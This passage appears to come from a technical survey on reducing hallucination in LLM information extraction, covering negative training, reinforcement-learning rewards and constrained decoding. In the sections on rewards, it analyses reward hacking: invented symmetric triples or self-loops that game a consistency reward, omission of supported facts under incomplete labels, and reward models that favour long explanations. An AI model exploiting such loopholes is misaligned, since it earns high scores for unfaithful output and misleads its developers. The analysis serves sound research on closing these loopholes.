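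The best proportion of absent types varies between models. *GLiNER* (2023), a smaller model that selects spans instead of writing text, did best when half the types in the prompt were absent. With none, it found more entities but made more false extractions, and with 75% it missed more real ones. *WhisperNER* (2024), which finds entities in speech, did best with about 66%. *KnowCoder* (2024) uses far fewer. It adds one absent type for every five that apply, and lists only absent types, five of them, for 5% of sentences. Its average F1 on the seven datasets in the UniversalNER test was 60.1%, but it also trained on far more data, so its score is weak evidence about the best proportion.

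A model trained on prompts that include absent types may still fail to reject them when a prompt lists a different number of types. Gui and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter Baichuan2 model on prompts that listed every type in a dataset, between 18 and 49 of them, most of which are absent from any one sentence. When the test prompts listed only ten types, performance fell sharply and the model tended to produce an answer for each. It may have learned roughly how many answers to give for a prompt of a given length. They solved this by asking for only four to six types at a time, in both training and use. Varying the number of types during training also seems to help. It improved GLiNER's F1 on unfamiliar datasets by more than 1.4 points, and *WhisperNER* reports fewer hallucinated entity labels.

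### Types that are easy to confuse

Most randomly chosen types are easy to reject. A sentence about job cuts is unlikely to mention a vehicle, but a model could easily label a "layoff" as a "dismissal" or a "resignation". Gui and colleagues found that confusion between similar types was the main cause of their models' mistakes. They built a dictionary of similar types for each dataset, so that a prompt containing "layoff" would usually also list types similar to it, along with a few random ones. The dictionary also saved computation. Asking about 48 types four at a time would take 12 prompts per sentence, and this method could reduce the number to three.

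Removing the dictionary noticeably lowered performance on one Chinese relation dataset and one Chinese event dataset, but changed little for entities. One proposed explanation is that entity types have clearer boundaries. Similarly, WhisperNER performed about as well when absent types were chosen at random as when they were chosen to resemble the correct ones. Training with similar absent types may therefore matter more for triples than the research on entities suggests.

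Comparisons between finished models show the benefit less clearly. On two English relation datasets that none of the models had trained on, Gui and colleagues' fine-tuned versions of four open models had average F1 scores between 36.4% and 39.7%. InstructUIE and YAYI-UIE, which trained on prompts listing all of a dataset's types, scored 37.4% and 38.6%. The models also differ in size and training data, so the ablation is the better evidence.

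### Teaching the model which words are not entities

A model can also learn from the words outside any entity. In *Rethinking Negative Instances for Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a 780-million-parameter model to copy the whole sentence and label every word. For "flew back to New York", it labels "flew", "back" and "to" as non-entities before it labels "New York".

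On unfamiliar datasets, F1 rose from 59.0% to 61.8%, and the rate of entities labelled with the wrong type fell from 16.7 to 14.4. Most of the improvement came from writing out the surrounding words, and a smaller part from labelling them. Ding and colleagues then placed ambiguous names such as Jordan, Amazon and Mercury after "flew to", and the model consistently identified them correctly. This suggests that it relied on context rather than the most common meaning of each name.

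Labeling every word makes the output much longer, and the model sometimes omits, adds or changes words in it. Ding and colleagues attribute these errors partly to exposure bias and wrote a program that matches the output to the original sentence. The method also suits entities better than triples, because a label on each word can't indicate which two entities a relation joins.

### When a type is missing only from the labels

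All these methods treat a type as absent if the labels don't include it, but many labels are incomplete. For example, ChatGPT's labels for UniversalNER include both "county" and "location". If a passage mentions a county and ChatGPT labelled it only as a county, "location" could enter the training data as an absent type, and the model would learn to answer that the passage contains no location. This is more likely with similar types than with random ones, because a sentence about a layoff may well describe a dismissal too.

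One response is to use only negatives that are almost certainly correct. *Towards DS-NER* (2025) tried this for entities labelled by distant supervision. If "Albert Einstein" is a labelled entity, an overlapping span such as "Einstein was" can't be an entity that the labels missed. Using only overlapping spans as negatives avoided false negatives, but F1 was lower than with spans chosen at random. The model learned to reject names with the wrong boundaries but saw too few examples of ordinary words that are not names.

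In *Calibrated Typed Decisions for Entity, Relation, and Event Extraction*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) record why each label is missing. They trained their model, CALON, on 84 sources. If a source labels every instance of its types, the training treats an unlabelled type as absent. If a source labels only some instances, an unlabelled type's status is unknown, and the training loss leaves it out. Treating unknown types as absent lowered F1 for entities, relations and events, although the effect was smaller and less consistent for entities and events when the prompt did not describe the types.

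CALON selects spans from the text and scores the relations between them, so it can't output an entity that isn't in the text. It still has to reject unrelated pairs, which can be much harder than naming the relation between related ones. Wang and colleagues compared it with GLiREL, an earlier relation classifier, on 18 datasets. When the models received only related pairs, GLiREL chose the correct relation 40% of the time and CALON 79%. When they had to consider every pair, GLiREL's average F1 was 2.6% and CALON's was 49.8%. The comparison favors CALON somewhat, because CALON also received descriptions of the relations, but GLiREL's score shows how easily false relations can outnumber true ones. A sentence with six entities has 30 ordered pairs. If three of them are related, a model that wrongly accepts 10% of the other 27 will add almost as many false relations as there are true ones.

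Most pairs are unrelated, so CALON's training gives unrelated pairs less weight to keep them from dominating the loss. This makes the model underestimate the chance that a pair is unrelated. If unrelated pairs have a tenth of the normal weight, the model will estimate only a 47% chance that a pair is unrelated when the true chance is 90%. Wang and colleagues correct the scores mathematically after training and then readjust the threshold for accepting a relation. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on relations fell from 0.25 to 0.10, with little change in F1.

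## Rewarding supported extractions with reinforcement learning

Training on corrupted triples and absent types teaches a model what to reject, but the loss still scores one token or one candidate at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model generates a complete extraction, a program or a second model scores it, and training makes high-scoring extractions more likely.

Scoring the whole output addresses two problems with cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy can penalize a model for listing Einstein's profession before his birthplace if the reference uses the opposite order, whereas a program that compares sets of triples gives both orders the same score. The model also trains on its own partial outputs, including their mistakes, which reduces exposure bias. However, a single score gives little information about which token was wrong.

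### Comparing several extractions of one sentence

Many recent systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. For each input, the model samples a group of outputs, and each receives a reward r. The advantage A of output i measures how far its reward is above or below the group's average, in standard deviations:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) ÷ (standard deviation of r)

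Suppose the sentence is "Einstein was born in Ulm and later worked in Zurich". The gold triples give his place of birth as Ulm and his work location as Zurich, and the reward is F1. Four sampled outputs might score as follows, with a mean of 0.54 and a standard deviation of 0.36.

| Output | F1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Both gold triples | 1.00 | +1.27 |
| Birthplace only | 0.67 | +0.35 |
| Birthplace and (Albert Einstein, nationality, Swiss) | 0.50 | −0.12 |
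| (Albert Einstein, place of death, Ulm) | 0.00 | −1.50 |

Training raises the probability of every token in an output with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of every token in an output with a negative advantage. The output containing the Swiss triple has a negative advantage, so training also slightly penalises the correct birthplace in it. But the birthplace appears in the two best outputs as well, so its probability should rise overall. The Swiss triple appears in no other output, so its probability should fall.

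GRPO limits the size of each update. If ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, training maximises the smaller of ρA and the same product with ρ restricted to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Once a token in a good output has become 20% more likely, increasing its probability further does not raise this value. A separate penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits updates but usually trains a second model of similar size to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computation.

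If all four outputs in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that sentence. This matters for negative examples, which are sentences with no facts to extract. Whitehouse and colleagues' REBEL model wrote triples for every such sentence, so a group of its outputs would contain no empty answer to reinforce. A model like this would first need ordinary training on negative examples.

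### Why F1 alone tolerates guesses

F1 is an obvious reward, but it can favor adding a triple that is probably wrong. If an output has m triples, c of them correct, and there are g gold triples, F1 is 2c ÷ (m + g). Adding one more triple with probability q of being correct changes the expected F1 to 2(c + q) ÷ (m + g + 1). This is higher whenever q is greater than c ÷ (m + g), which is half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.5, a guess with a 30% chance of being correct raises the expected reward. Developers who want fewer hallucinations therefore have reason to add other terms to the reward.

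Li, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond path selection*, combined four terms to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on scientific papers. They call the method R²GRPO, and its reward is

R = w₁R_F1 + w₂R_span + w₃R_relevancy + w₄R_rule

where the weights w are adjustable. R_span gives partial credit for inexact entity boundaries by dividing the number of words shared by the predicted and gold spans by the number of words in either. "Entity recognition" would score two thirds against "named entity recognition". R_relevancy rewards the model for citing text that appears in the source, and subtracts a penalty for long citations so that it can't simply quote the whole sentence. R_rule rewards reasoning that follows certain patterns, such as explaining how a verb implies a relation.

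The last two terms only weakly test whether the text supports an extraction. A model could quote "born in Ulm" accurately and still conclude that Einstein died there. It could also earn some of the rule reward by writing phrases such as "leads to", one of the patterns Li and colleagues list, even if its reasoning was unsound.

The table gives relation F1 on SciER, a dataset of scientific papers, and on papers outside its domain. MimicSFT is ordinary fine-tuning in which the model first writes a fixed reasoning template that goes from entities to relations to the final answer.

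| Training | SciER | Out of domain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.09% | 4.20% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42.22% | 19.45% |
| GRPO with F1 as the only reward | 48.84% | 42.34% |
| R²GRPO | 54.59% | 45.72% |
| MimicSFT | 56.02% | 50.74% |
| MimicSFT, then R²GRPO | 66.81% | 55.08% |

R²GRPO scored 5.75 points higher than F1-only GRPO on SciER and 3.38 points higher out of domain. Li and colleagues compared whole training methods rather than removing one reward at a time, so their ablation can't show whether the evidence term helped. F1 also doesn't show whether the extra correct triples came with fewer unsupported ones. MimicSFT alone did better than R²GRPO alone, which suggests that much of the combined gain came from the template. The combination beat HGERE, an older supervised extractor, on SciER (66.81% against 62.32%) but not out of domain (55.08% against 61.31%).

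Reinforcement learning may help more on unfamiliar text, where F1-only GRPO scored more than twice as high as ordinary fine-tuning. *R1-RE* (Dai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also reports good transfer. Its 7-billion-parameter relation extractor, which follows written annotation guidelines, averaged about 70% accuracy out of domain, similar to GPT-4o.

### Rewarding words that appear in the source

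A reward can target hallucination more directly by checking the output against the text. *EAGER* (Adjali, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this for event extraction, in which a model finds the words that signal an event, along with the event's participants, or arguments. Its groundedness reward is the average support for the predicted spans, based on whether they appear verbatim in the source. Other terms reward accuracy, valid format, coverage and precise spans, or penalise predicting more events and arguments than the gold data contain.

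Verbatim matching, like any search for names, can't catch an unsupported relation between entities that the text does mention. Closed extraction could use verbatim matching only if the model also wrote mention spans.

Adjali and colleagues started with rewards for accuracy and format, then added the others one at a time and all together. Across seven datasets, every addition reduced errors of invention and increased errors of omission:

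- Hallucinations fell by 152 to 196.
- Extra arguments fell by 2,086 to 3,917.
- Missing arguments rose by 430 to 2,422.

The groundedness reward caused the largest rise in missing arguments. A model can avoid unsupported spans by writing fewer spans, and the groundedness score does not penalise omissions. Using all the rewards limited the rise to 956. Average F1 was 27.36% with the two starting rewards, 28.73% with groundedness added and 30.79% with all of them. *MeasHalu* (2026), which extracts scientific measurements, similarly pairs a reward for grounding with a bonus for recovering every part of a record.

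The extra rewards helped only when the outputs in each group varied enough. Adjali and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that gave each sample in a group a prompt with different absent event types, which made some samples harder than others. Without this variation, the full set of rewards reached an average F1 of 22.54%, slightly below the 23.56% reached with the accuracy and format rewards alone.

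### Consistency and incomplete labels

Triples can also be checked against one another. If a document makes Marie the spouse of Pierre, then Pierre is the spouse of Marie. Sun (2026), in *When Does Consistency Pay Off?*, turned such rules into a reward for extraction from whole documents:

R = 0.7 × F1 + 0.2 × consistency + 0.1 × format

Consistency is the share of applicable rules that the output satisfies, and the format term checks that the output uses valid labels. Sun first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on gold triples, then applied GRPO. The table shows F1 before and after GRPO, averaged over three runs. The DocRED and Re-DocRED columns show scores for the same predictions on the same 998 documents, but Re-DocRED has more complete labels. DWIE is a separate dataset with nearly complete labels.

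| | DocRED | Re-DocRED | DWIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 0.407 | 0.339 | 0.721 |
| After GRPO | 0.431 | 0.334 | 0.740 |

The gain on DocRED disappears on Re-DocRED, which has better labels. F1 falls slightly there, but the fall is not statistically significant. GRPO had cut the number of predictions by 18%, and about 20% of those it removed were true relations missing from DocRED's labels. By the same arithmetic as for adding a triple, removing triples raises F1 only if the share of them that is correct is below half the current F1. That threshold is about 17% on Re-DocRED, so removing predictions that are 20% correct should lower F1 slightly, as it did.

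The main danger of using incomplete gold labels as a reward is that the model learns to omit supported facts, and its score on those labels doesn't show this loss. On these documents, DocRED has only about a third as many triples as Re-DocRED. Suppose a model can reliably identify supported triples but can't predict which ones the annotators recorded. Each supported triple then has about a one in three chance of matching a label, so once F1 exceeds two thirds, leaving it out increases the expected reward. Rogulsky and colleagues found that ordinary training on incomplete labels also lowers recall, but reinforcement learning adds a direct penalty whenever the model outputs a supported fact that the annotators missed.

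The DWIE gain looks more genuine, because the number of predictions fell by only 1.7% and precision and recall both rose. But the consistency reward probably does not explain it, because consistency fell from 0.909 to 0.900. On DocRED, consistency rose from 0.567 to between 0.607 and 0.667, but dropping triples can also raise consistency. For example, deleting a spouse triple whose reverse is missing removes a violation without adding a fact. Sun also removed individual rule families from the reward on DWIE and found no significant effect on F1, but those rules applied too rarely for the test to be informative.

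### Loopholes in the reward

Two invented spouse triples can satisfy the symmetry rule, so consistency is not evidence of support. Sun gives an example of how a careless reward could encourage such triples. Suppose a model extracts all ten gold triples from a document and none triggers a rule. If consistency counts as 0 when no rule applies, the reward is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. Adding two false triples that satisfy a symmetry rule lowers F1 to 0.909 but raises consistency to 1, for a total reward of 0.936. If consistency instead counted as 1 when no rule applies, a model could earn 0.2 by writing too little to trigger a rule.

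Sun therefore drops the consistency term when no rule applies and rescales the other weights. The correct output in the example now scores 1, and adding the false triples no longer raises the reward. But the reward can still be exploited with self-loops, which are triples with the same subject and object, such as (Ulm, country, Ulm). An output made only of self-loops has an F1 of zero and triggers no rule, but it passes the format check because its labels are valid. Its reward is 0.1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.1) = 0.125, while an empty output scores 0.

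That small difference can have a large effect because GRPO scores each output relative to its group. If three outputs are empty and one contains only self-loops, the standard formula gives the self-loops an advantage of +1.73 and each empty output −0.58. Sun saw no sign that the model exploited the flaw, but proposes fixing it by awarding the format score only to triples that the evaluation program accepts.

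Rewards for hallucination-free output can also penalise a correct empty answer. *STAR-OPD* (2026), which extracts opinions as four-part records, uses

R_hall = 0 if the output is empty, otherwise 1 − (hallucinated records ÷ all records)

This stops a model from earning full marks by writing nothing, which is reasonable if every training text contains an opinion. Adjali and colleagues' groundedness reward also gives an empty output zero. Half the sentences in WebIE have no facts, so either rule would give the lowest possible score to the correct, empty output for those sentences. F1 does not fix this, because it is undefined when both the output and the gold set are empty. A reward for web extraction should explicitly give an empty output full marks when the gold set is also empty, and zero otherwise.

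### Learning the reward from the relevant text

Some systems score outputs with a trained reward model instead of a formula. The reward model learns from pairs of responses in which one is preferred to the other, and it can learn to favor irrelevant features, such as long explanations. The extractor may then produce those features instead of better answers, a problem called reward hacking.

*Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement* addresses this by hiding irrelevant material from the reward model, a method called causal reward modelling. The reward model receives only the task definition, a simplified sentence, the two entities, a description of the grammatical path between them, and the predicted relation. It does not receive the extractor's explanation or the worked examples that encouraged the co-occurrence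 errors described earlier. The extractor then trains with PPO.

The table shows how often Qwen2.5-14B predicted a relation when the correct answer was "no relation". The full system also simplifies sentences and reviews all the predictions for a sentence together.

| Method | Average of eight datasets | TACRED | SciERC | NYT11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on labelled examples | 42.5% | 13.4% | 56.8% | 65.1% |
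| PPO with an ordinary reward model | 23.1% | 5.3% | 31.4% | 45.3% |
| Full system | 7.9% | 3.6% | 12.6% | 13.5% |

The full system also had the highest average F1, at 85.9% compared with 76.6% for ordinary PPO, so it did not achieve this simply by answering "no relation" more often. On SciERC, the rate of false relations rose from 12.6% to 31.4% without causal reward modelling, to 21.9% without the grammatical information and to 15.1% without the final review. This suggests the causal reward mattered most. But ordinary PPO, which lacks all three components, also has a rate of 31.4%, so on this measure the other two appear to add nothing without the causal reward. That is possible, but repeating the experiment would make the result more convincing.

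Reinforcement learning had a smaller advantage with a larger model. For a model with 72 billion parameters, the rate on SciERC was 10.8% with fine-tuning, 10.6% with ordinary PPO and 5.5% with the full system. PPO training also took about four and a half days. When gold relations are available, a program can compare the predicted relation with the correct one. This excludes explanations from the score without a learned reward model. The study did not compare its method with this simpler reward. It also supplied the entity pairs in advance, so the results do not cover invented entities.

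### Training for faithfulness on other tasks

Training can also reward a model for following a text that contradicts its stored facts. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, built 10,000 question-answering examples from Wikidata triples. For each example, GPT-4o wrote a passage and a question whose answer was the triple's object. In some examples, they replaced the object with a similar but false one before GPT-4o wrote the passage. A passage might then give Einstein's birthplace as Munich, and only "Munich" would earn the reward.

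With exact-match accuracy as the only reward for content, models learned to copy fragments of the passage even when a task called for full sentences. Si and colleagues therefore had the model write a long answer as well as a short one. They rewarded the long answer if the model could use it to answer the question correctly without the original passage.

For Llama-3-8B, the average score on 11 tasks rose from 47.7% to 70.3%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples reached 50.9%. Replacing the counterfactual passages with factual ones lowered the trained model's exact-match average on the short-answer tasks from 67.7% to 62.6%, so learning to follow false passages contributed to the gain.

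The 11 tasks covered question answering, multiple choice, summarisation and text simplification, but not information extraction. Some transfer is plausible, because recovering the object of a triple from a passage, as question answering does, is close to extracting the whole triple. But a question already specifies the subject and relation, whereas an extractor has to decide which facts are present. The training passages were also written to contain an answer.

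An example from Si and colleagues shows why that difference matters. The question was what Greeks say when they break plates. The original Qwen model's answer was that the passages did not specify. The trained model's answer cited a sitcom character who shouts "Opa!" while breaking plates, and suggested that this might be a common Greek phrase. Si and colleagues present this as an improvement, and it is a helpful answer to a question, but it would have very little support as an extracted fact about Greek custom.

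## Restricting the output to valid entities and relations

Constrained decoding prevents the model from generating invalid names, whereas training only makes them less likely. At each step, the decoder blocks every token that cannot lead to a valid output, without changing the model's weights. Every entity and relation in the output therefore exists in the knowledge base, but the source text may still not support the triple.

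### A trie of three names

Suppose a knowledge base contains only Albert Einstein, the Albert Einstein College of Medicine and Alfred Einstein, the musicologist. A prefix trie stores these names as a tree in which names that begin alike share a branch. If each word is one token, the trie looks like this:

```
start ─┬─ Albert ── Einstein ─┬─ (end of name)
       │                      └─ College ── of ── Medicine ── (end of name)
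       └─ Alfred ── Einstein ── (end of name)
```

The decoder starts at the left of the tree and follows one branch with each token it generates. At each step, it can generate only the tokens that come next on the tree.

| Written so far | Allowed next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | "Albert" or "Alfred" |
| Albert | "Einstein" |
| Albert Einstein | "College", or end the name |
| Alfred | "Einstein" |

For the sentence "Einstein was born in Ulm", the model might give "Einstein" a probability of 0.50 as the first token of the subject, "Albert" 0.40, "Alfred" 0.02 and all other tokens 0.08. Without a constraint, the most likely first token is "Einstein", but none of the three names starts with it. With the trie, the decoder sets the probability of "Einstein" to zero and chooses "Albert".

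Many systems then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one, which would give "Albert" 0.95 and "Alfred" 0.05. *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (De Cao, Izacard and colleagues, 2020) reports better results without this step in GENRE, an entity linking model that generates Wikipedia titles. One likely reason is that rescaling hides how improbable a forced token was. After "Alfred", the trie allows only "Einstein", so rescaling gives that token a probability of 1 even if the model gave it 0.01. Without rescaling, the low probability stays in the score, and beam search can drop the name in favor of a higher-scoring one.

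GENRE's trie of about six million Wikipedia titles takes up roughly 600 MB. Decoding time depends on the length of the names, which average six tokens, not on how many names there are. Developers can add an entity by adding its name to the trie, without retraining the model. De Cao and colleagues tested this with 50 Wikipedia articles newer than GENRE's training data. GENRE linked all 19 mentions that matched the article's title exactly, and 14 of the other 31.

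### GenIE's two levels

Josifoski and colleagues restricted GenIE to Wikidata entities that have an English Wikipedia page, so that every entity has a unique name. This left 5,891,959 entities and 857 relations, which can form about 3 × 10¹⁶ subject-relation-object triples.

GenIE's trie of names takes up about 200 MB, or 34 bytes per name. At that rate, a trie of every possible triple would need about a million terabytes. Even a trie that large would cover only outputs with a single triple, and a sentence can state several.

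A single trie covering every possible output would consist almost entirely of repetition, because the same six million object names would follow every pairing of subject and relation. GenIE instead stores the entity names once and the relation names once, in separate tries. A structural rule determines which trie applies at each point in the output.

| Position in the output | What the decoder may write |
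|---|---|
| Start of a triple | The SUBJECT marker |
| After SUBJECT | A name from the entity trie, then the RELATION marker |
| After RELATION | A name from the relation trie, then the OBJECT marker |
| After OBJECT | A name from the entity trie, then the END marker |
| After END | Another SUBJECT marker, or nothing more |

The tries restrict each slot separately, so they allow any combination of valid names, including false triples such as (Albert Einstein, place of death, Ulm) and (Ulm, spouse, Germany).

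Constraints raised GenIE's precision on REBEL from 65.30% to 68.02% and its recall from 67.12% to 69.87%. A program that deleted invalid names after generation could have raised precision but not recall. Recall probably rose because the tries led the model to generate correct names in place of invalid ones, such as "Albert Einstein" instead of "Einstein".

De Cao and colleagues found a larger effect in entity disambiguation, where the mention is already marked and the model only has to name the entity. GENRE's average F1 was 79.6% without constraints, 85.1% with a trie of all Wikipedia titles, and 88.8% when each mention had its own short list of candidates. A shorter list rules out more wrong answers, but the model cannot answer correctly if the list omits the right entity.

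### WebIE's empty output and partial constraints

Whitehouse and colleagues adapted GenIE's tries to web text, where many sentences contain no facts. At the first step, their decoder can either write the SUBJECT marker or end the output. If it always had to write the marker, the model would have to hallucinate at least one triple for every sentence without facts.

Entity-Prompt needed another change because it lists mention spans and their Wikipedia titles before the triples. A span such as "Obama" often differs from the title, so the entity trie would block it. The decoder therefore generates the list without constraints and applies the tries only once the triples begin. This partial constraint raised Entity-Prompt's F1 on REBEL by 4.55 points, compared with a 2.51-point gain for the model trained on triples alone.

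The free part of the output can still contain invented spans. GENRE uses a stricter rule when it has to find mentions as well as link them. It copies the whole input and inserts links as it goes:

- Outside a mention, the decoder may copy the next token of the input or open a mention.
- Inside a mention, it may copy the next token or close the mention.
- After closing a mention, it must write a title from the entity trie.

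Every mention span is then a real stretch of the input. A similar rule for Entity-Prompt's list would make invented spans impossible.

### Results with and without the tries

The table shows results for pretrained BART on the part of WebIE's test set that crowd workers checked. Each cell gives the score without the tries, then with them.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Negative accuracy |
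|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL | 17.95% → 15.98% | 30.02% → 34.92% | 22.47% → 21.93% | 1.97% → 0% |
| WebIE | 53.40% → 57.00% | 62.36% → 65.91% | 57.53% → 61.13% | 93.58% → 94.18% |
| Both | 53.18% → 55.22% | 68.41% → 71.25% | 59.84% → 62.22% | 82.96% → 82.59% |

The tries helped both models trained on WebIE. For the model trained on WebIE alone, the number of triples that matched no gold triple fell modestly, from about 54 to 50 per 100 gold triples.

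For the model trained on REBEL alone, unmatched triples rose from about 137 to 184 per 100 gold triples with the tries. Its negative accuracy was close to zero with or without them, and the 1.97% it scored without them may not reflect correct abstention. Some of its unconstrained outputs were probably malformed, and a program that found no readable triple in them would have counted them as empty. The tries would turn these outputs into well-formed false triples, which would also explain part of the rise in unmatched triples.

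On WebIE, the tries reduced precision only for the pretrained BART model trained on REBEL, which contains no negative examples. This result doesn't fit Whitehouse and colleagues' explanation that the tries may reduce precision because the models also learn to handle negative examples.

The largest gains came on Wiki-NRE, which none of the models had trained on. The tries raised F1 there from 30.11% to 43.70% for the model trained on both REBEL and WebIE, by 9.62 points for the model trained on REBEL alone, and by 12.33 points for the model trained on WebIE alone. A model may be more likely to get a title slightly wrong on unfamiliar data, and a trie can fix that kind of error.

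### When the right entity is not on the list

A constraint can also turn a harmless error into a harmful one. *Learn to Not Link* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a 1996 news report from Brussels by a journalist called Peter Blackburn. The candidate entries on Wikipedia under that name were for a Scottish bishop who died in 1616, a nineteenth-century British politician and an Australian badminton player.

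Suppose an extractor should output that the journalist worked in Brussels. Without constraints, it might write the subject as "Peter Blackburn (journalist)", which a simple lookup would flag because that name is not in the knowledge base. If the trie holds only the three other men, the decoder can only complete "Peter Blackburn" as one of their names. The output might then state that a bishop who died in 1616 worked in Brussels, and the same lookup would accept it because every name in the triple is valid.

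Missing entities are common in news. In AIDA, a widely used entity linking dataset, 20.41% of mentions are labeled as having no entry in the knowledge base. Zhu and colleagues checked 300 of these and found that about 10% did have an entry, which still leaves nearly a fifth of all mentions without one. They note that recent linking models, including GENRE, generally assume that a correct entry exists.

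One remedy is to add an output that means "no entry" and train the model to use it. Zhu and colleagues built a dataset in which about a third of mentions have no correct entry, and trained several linkers on it. GENRE recognised 62.84% of the mentions with no entry. A model that scores each candidate against the text, and rejects them all if none reaches 0.5, recognised 88.89%. GENRE was also much worse at linking mentions that did have an entry (54.00% against 84.09%), so its poor performance was not limited to missing entries.

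### JSON that matches a schema

For large language models that return JSON, a JSON schema specifies the output's required fields and the type of each value. Software such as Outlines and XGrammar turns the schema into rules that block invalid tokens during generation. This works like GenIE's structural rule, but usually without the entity trie, so if the schema defines "birthplace" as a string, the model can write any text there. A schema can also list the permitted values for a field, which is practical for a few hundred relations but not for six million entities.

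*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measures how often valid JSON contains the right values. It tests 21 models by giving them a text, a question and a schema, then comparing each value in the response with a checked answer. The table shows results for some of the models on 5,000 records drawn from Wikipedia passages. The averages give more weight to records with more complex schemas.

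| Model | Output matches the schema | Values correct | Whole response correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 48.6% |
| Schematron-8B | 99.0% | 75.4% | 38.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.4% | 80.9% | 45.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 52.6% |

GLM-4.7 had the highest value accuracy of all 21 models, and GPT-5.4 matched the schema most often. On text recovered from scanned documents, the best value accuracy was 67.2%. On meeting transcripts it was 23.7%, even though most models matched the schema more than 80% of the time.

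Some of the wrong values were hallucinations. In one transcript, a product's target market was people aged 15 to 35, but a model wrote "25 to 35". The scoring also counts harmless differences as wrong, such as "United States" for "American" or a list in a different order, so the share of wrong values is an upper limit on hallucination. Newer models may do better.

In these runs, the schema appeared only in the prompt. Singh and colleagues also tested three models on 115 meeting transcripts with the provider enforcing the schema. An output that fails the schema scores zero for its values, so dividing value accuracy by the share of valid outputs gives the value accuracy of the valid outputs. The table shows results without enforcement, then with it.

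| Model | Output matches the schema | Values correct | Values correct in valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 95.6% | 23.7% → 27.0% | 27.6% → 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% → 86.9% | 19.0% → 21.2% | 24.6% → 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% → 80.8% | 18.0% → 17.3% | 20.7% → 21.4% |

Enforcement changed how many outputs were valid but hardly affected the accuracy of the values in them. Even with enforcement, no model produced only valid outputs. The limit of 2,048 tokens per response may be one reason, because JSON that is cut off partway is invalid even when the rules are enforced.

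### Blanks that become wrong values

*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested enforcement on 995 synthetic workplace emails, such as requests for sick leave. Every prompt contained the schema and an example. The table gives totals across all the models tested.

| Outcome | Schema in the prompt only | Schema also enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct outputs | 7,791 | 7,646 |
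| Failed outputs | 1,597 | 18 |
| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |

Enforcement nearly eliminated failures but increased the number of mistakes by 46%. Part of that increase comes from how mistakes were counted, because a failed output has no values to mark as wrong. But mistakes also increased in strong models that rarely failed. With enforcement, the number of emails on which GPT-4o made at least one error rose from 473 to 555, while the share of those emails with a missing value fell from 9.3% to 5.0%.

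Every email in this test contained all the requested information, so a blank was always an omission. For web pages, a blank is often correct, and a schema that requires a value forces the model to make one up, as GPT-5.5 did in Usman's experiment with social media posts. Allowing a null value in each field lets the model return nothing when the information is missing, much like WebIE's empty output.

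### Whether constraints reduce accuracy

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that constraints cannot reduce accuracy under certain conditions. Let y* be the correct output, with n tokens, and let Zₜ be the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at step t. With rescaling, the probability of the correct output becomes

p_constrained(y* | x) = p(y* | x) ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

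No Z can exceed 1, so the probability of the correct output rises or stays the same. If it was 0.60 and the Z values multiply to 0.80, it rises to 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

The proof assumes that the constraint allows the correct output. The Peter Blackburn case violates this assumption because the trie excludes the correct answer, and rescaling distributes that answer's original probability among the wrong ones. The proof also compares outputs that follow the same prompt and reasoning, and it counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong.

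Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and letter puzzles. With the prompt and format held constant, constrained decoding consistently matched or beat free decoding. Rules about the content of the answer, such as requiring exactly four letters, helped more than rules about format. An entity trie also restricts content, but none of the tasks involved extraction.

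In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) also found gains in five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Constraining the output with XGrammar made every output valid and raised the content accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 77.1% to 98.6%. Some of the errors it fixed were simple, such as a price written as text instead of a number. When the same model had to send an email under the constraint, it produced a valid message whose body read only "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The test had only 14 tasks, three of which involved extraction.

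*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), however, reports that enforcing a grammar lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Asking for JSON without enforcing a grammar had a smaller effect, ranging from a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 3.4. The losses from enforcing a grammar don't contradict the proof if the scoring accepted correct answers from the unconstrained runs in a format that the grammar excludes, or if the grammar changed the reasoning before the answer.

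*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) attributes the damage to steps where the model gives valid tokens very little probability. If the valid tokens have a combined probability of 2%, rescaling multiplies each one's probability by 50, and a small and perhaps accidental preference among them can decide the output. The paper proposes letting the model write an unconstrained draft, then generating the constrained output with the draft in its context. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the share of answers that were both valid and correct from 15.24% to 39.0% for a 1-billion-parameter model.

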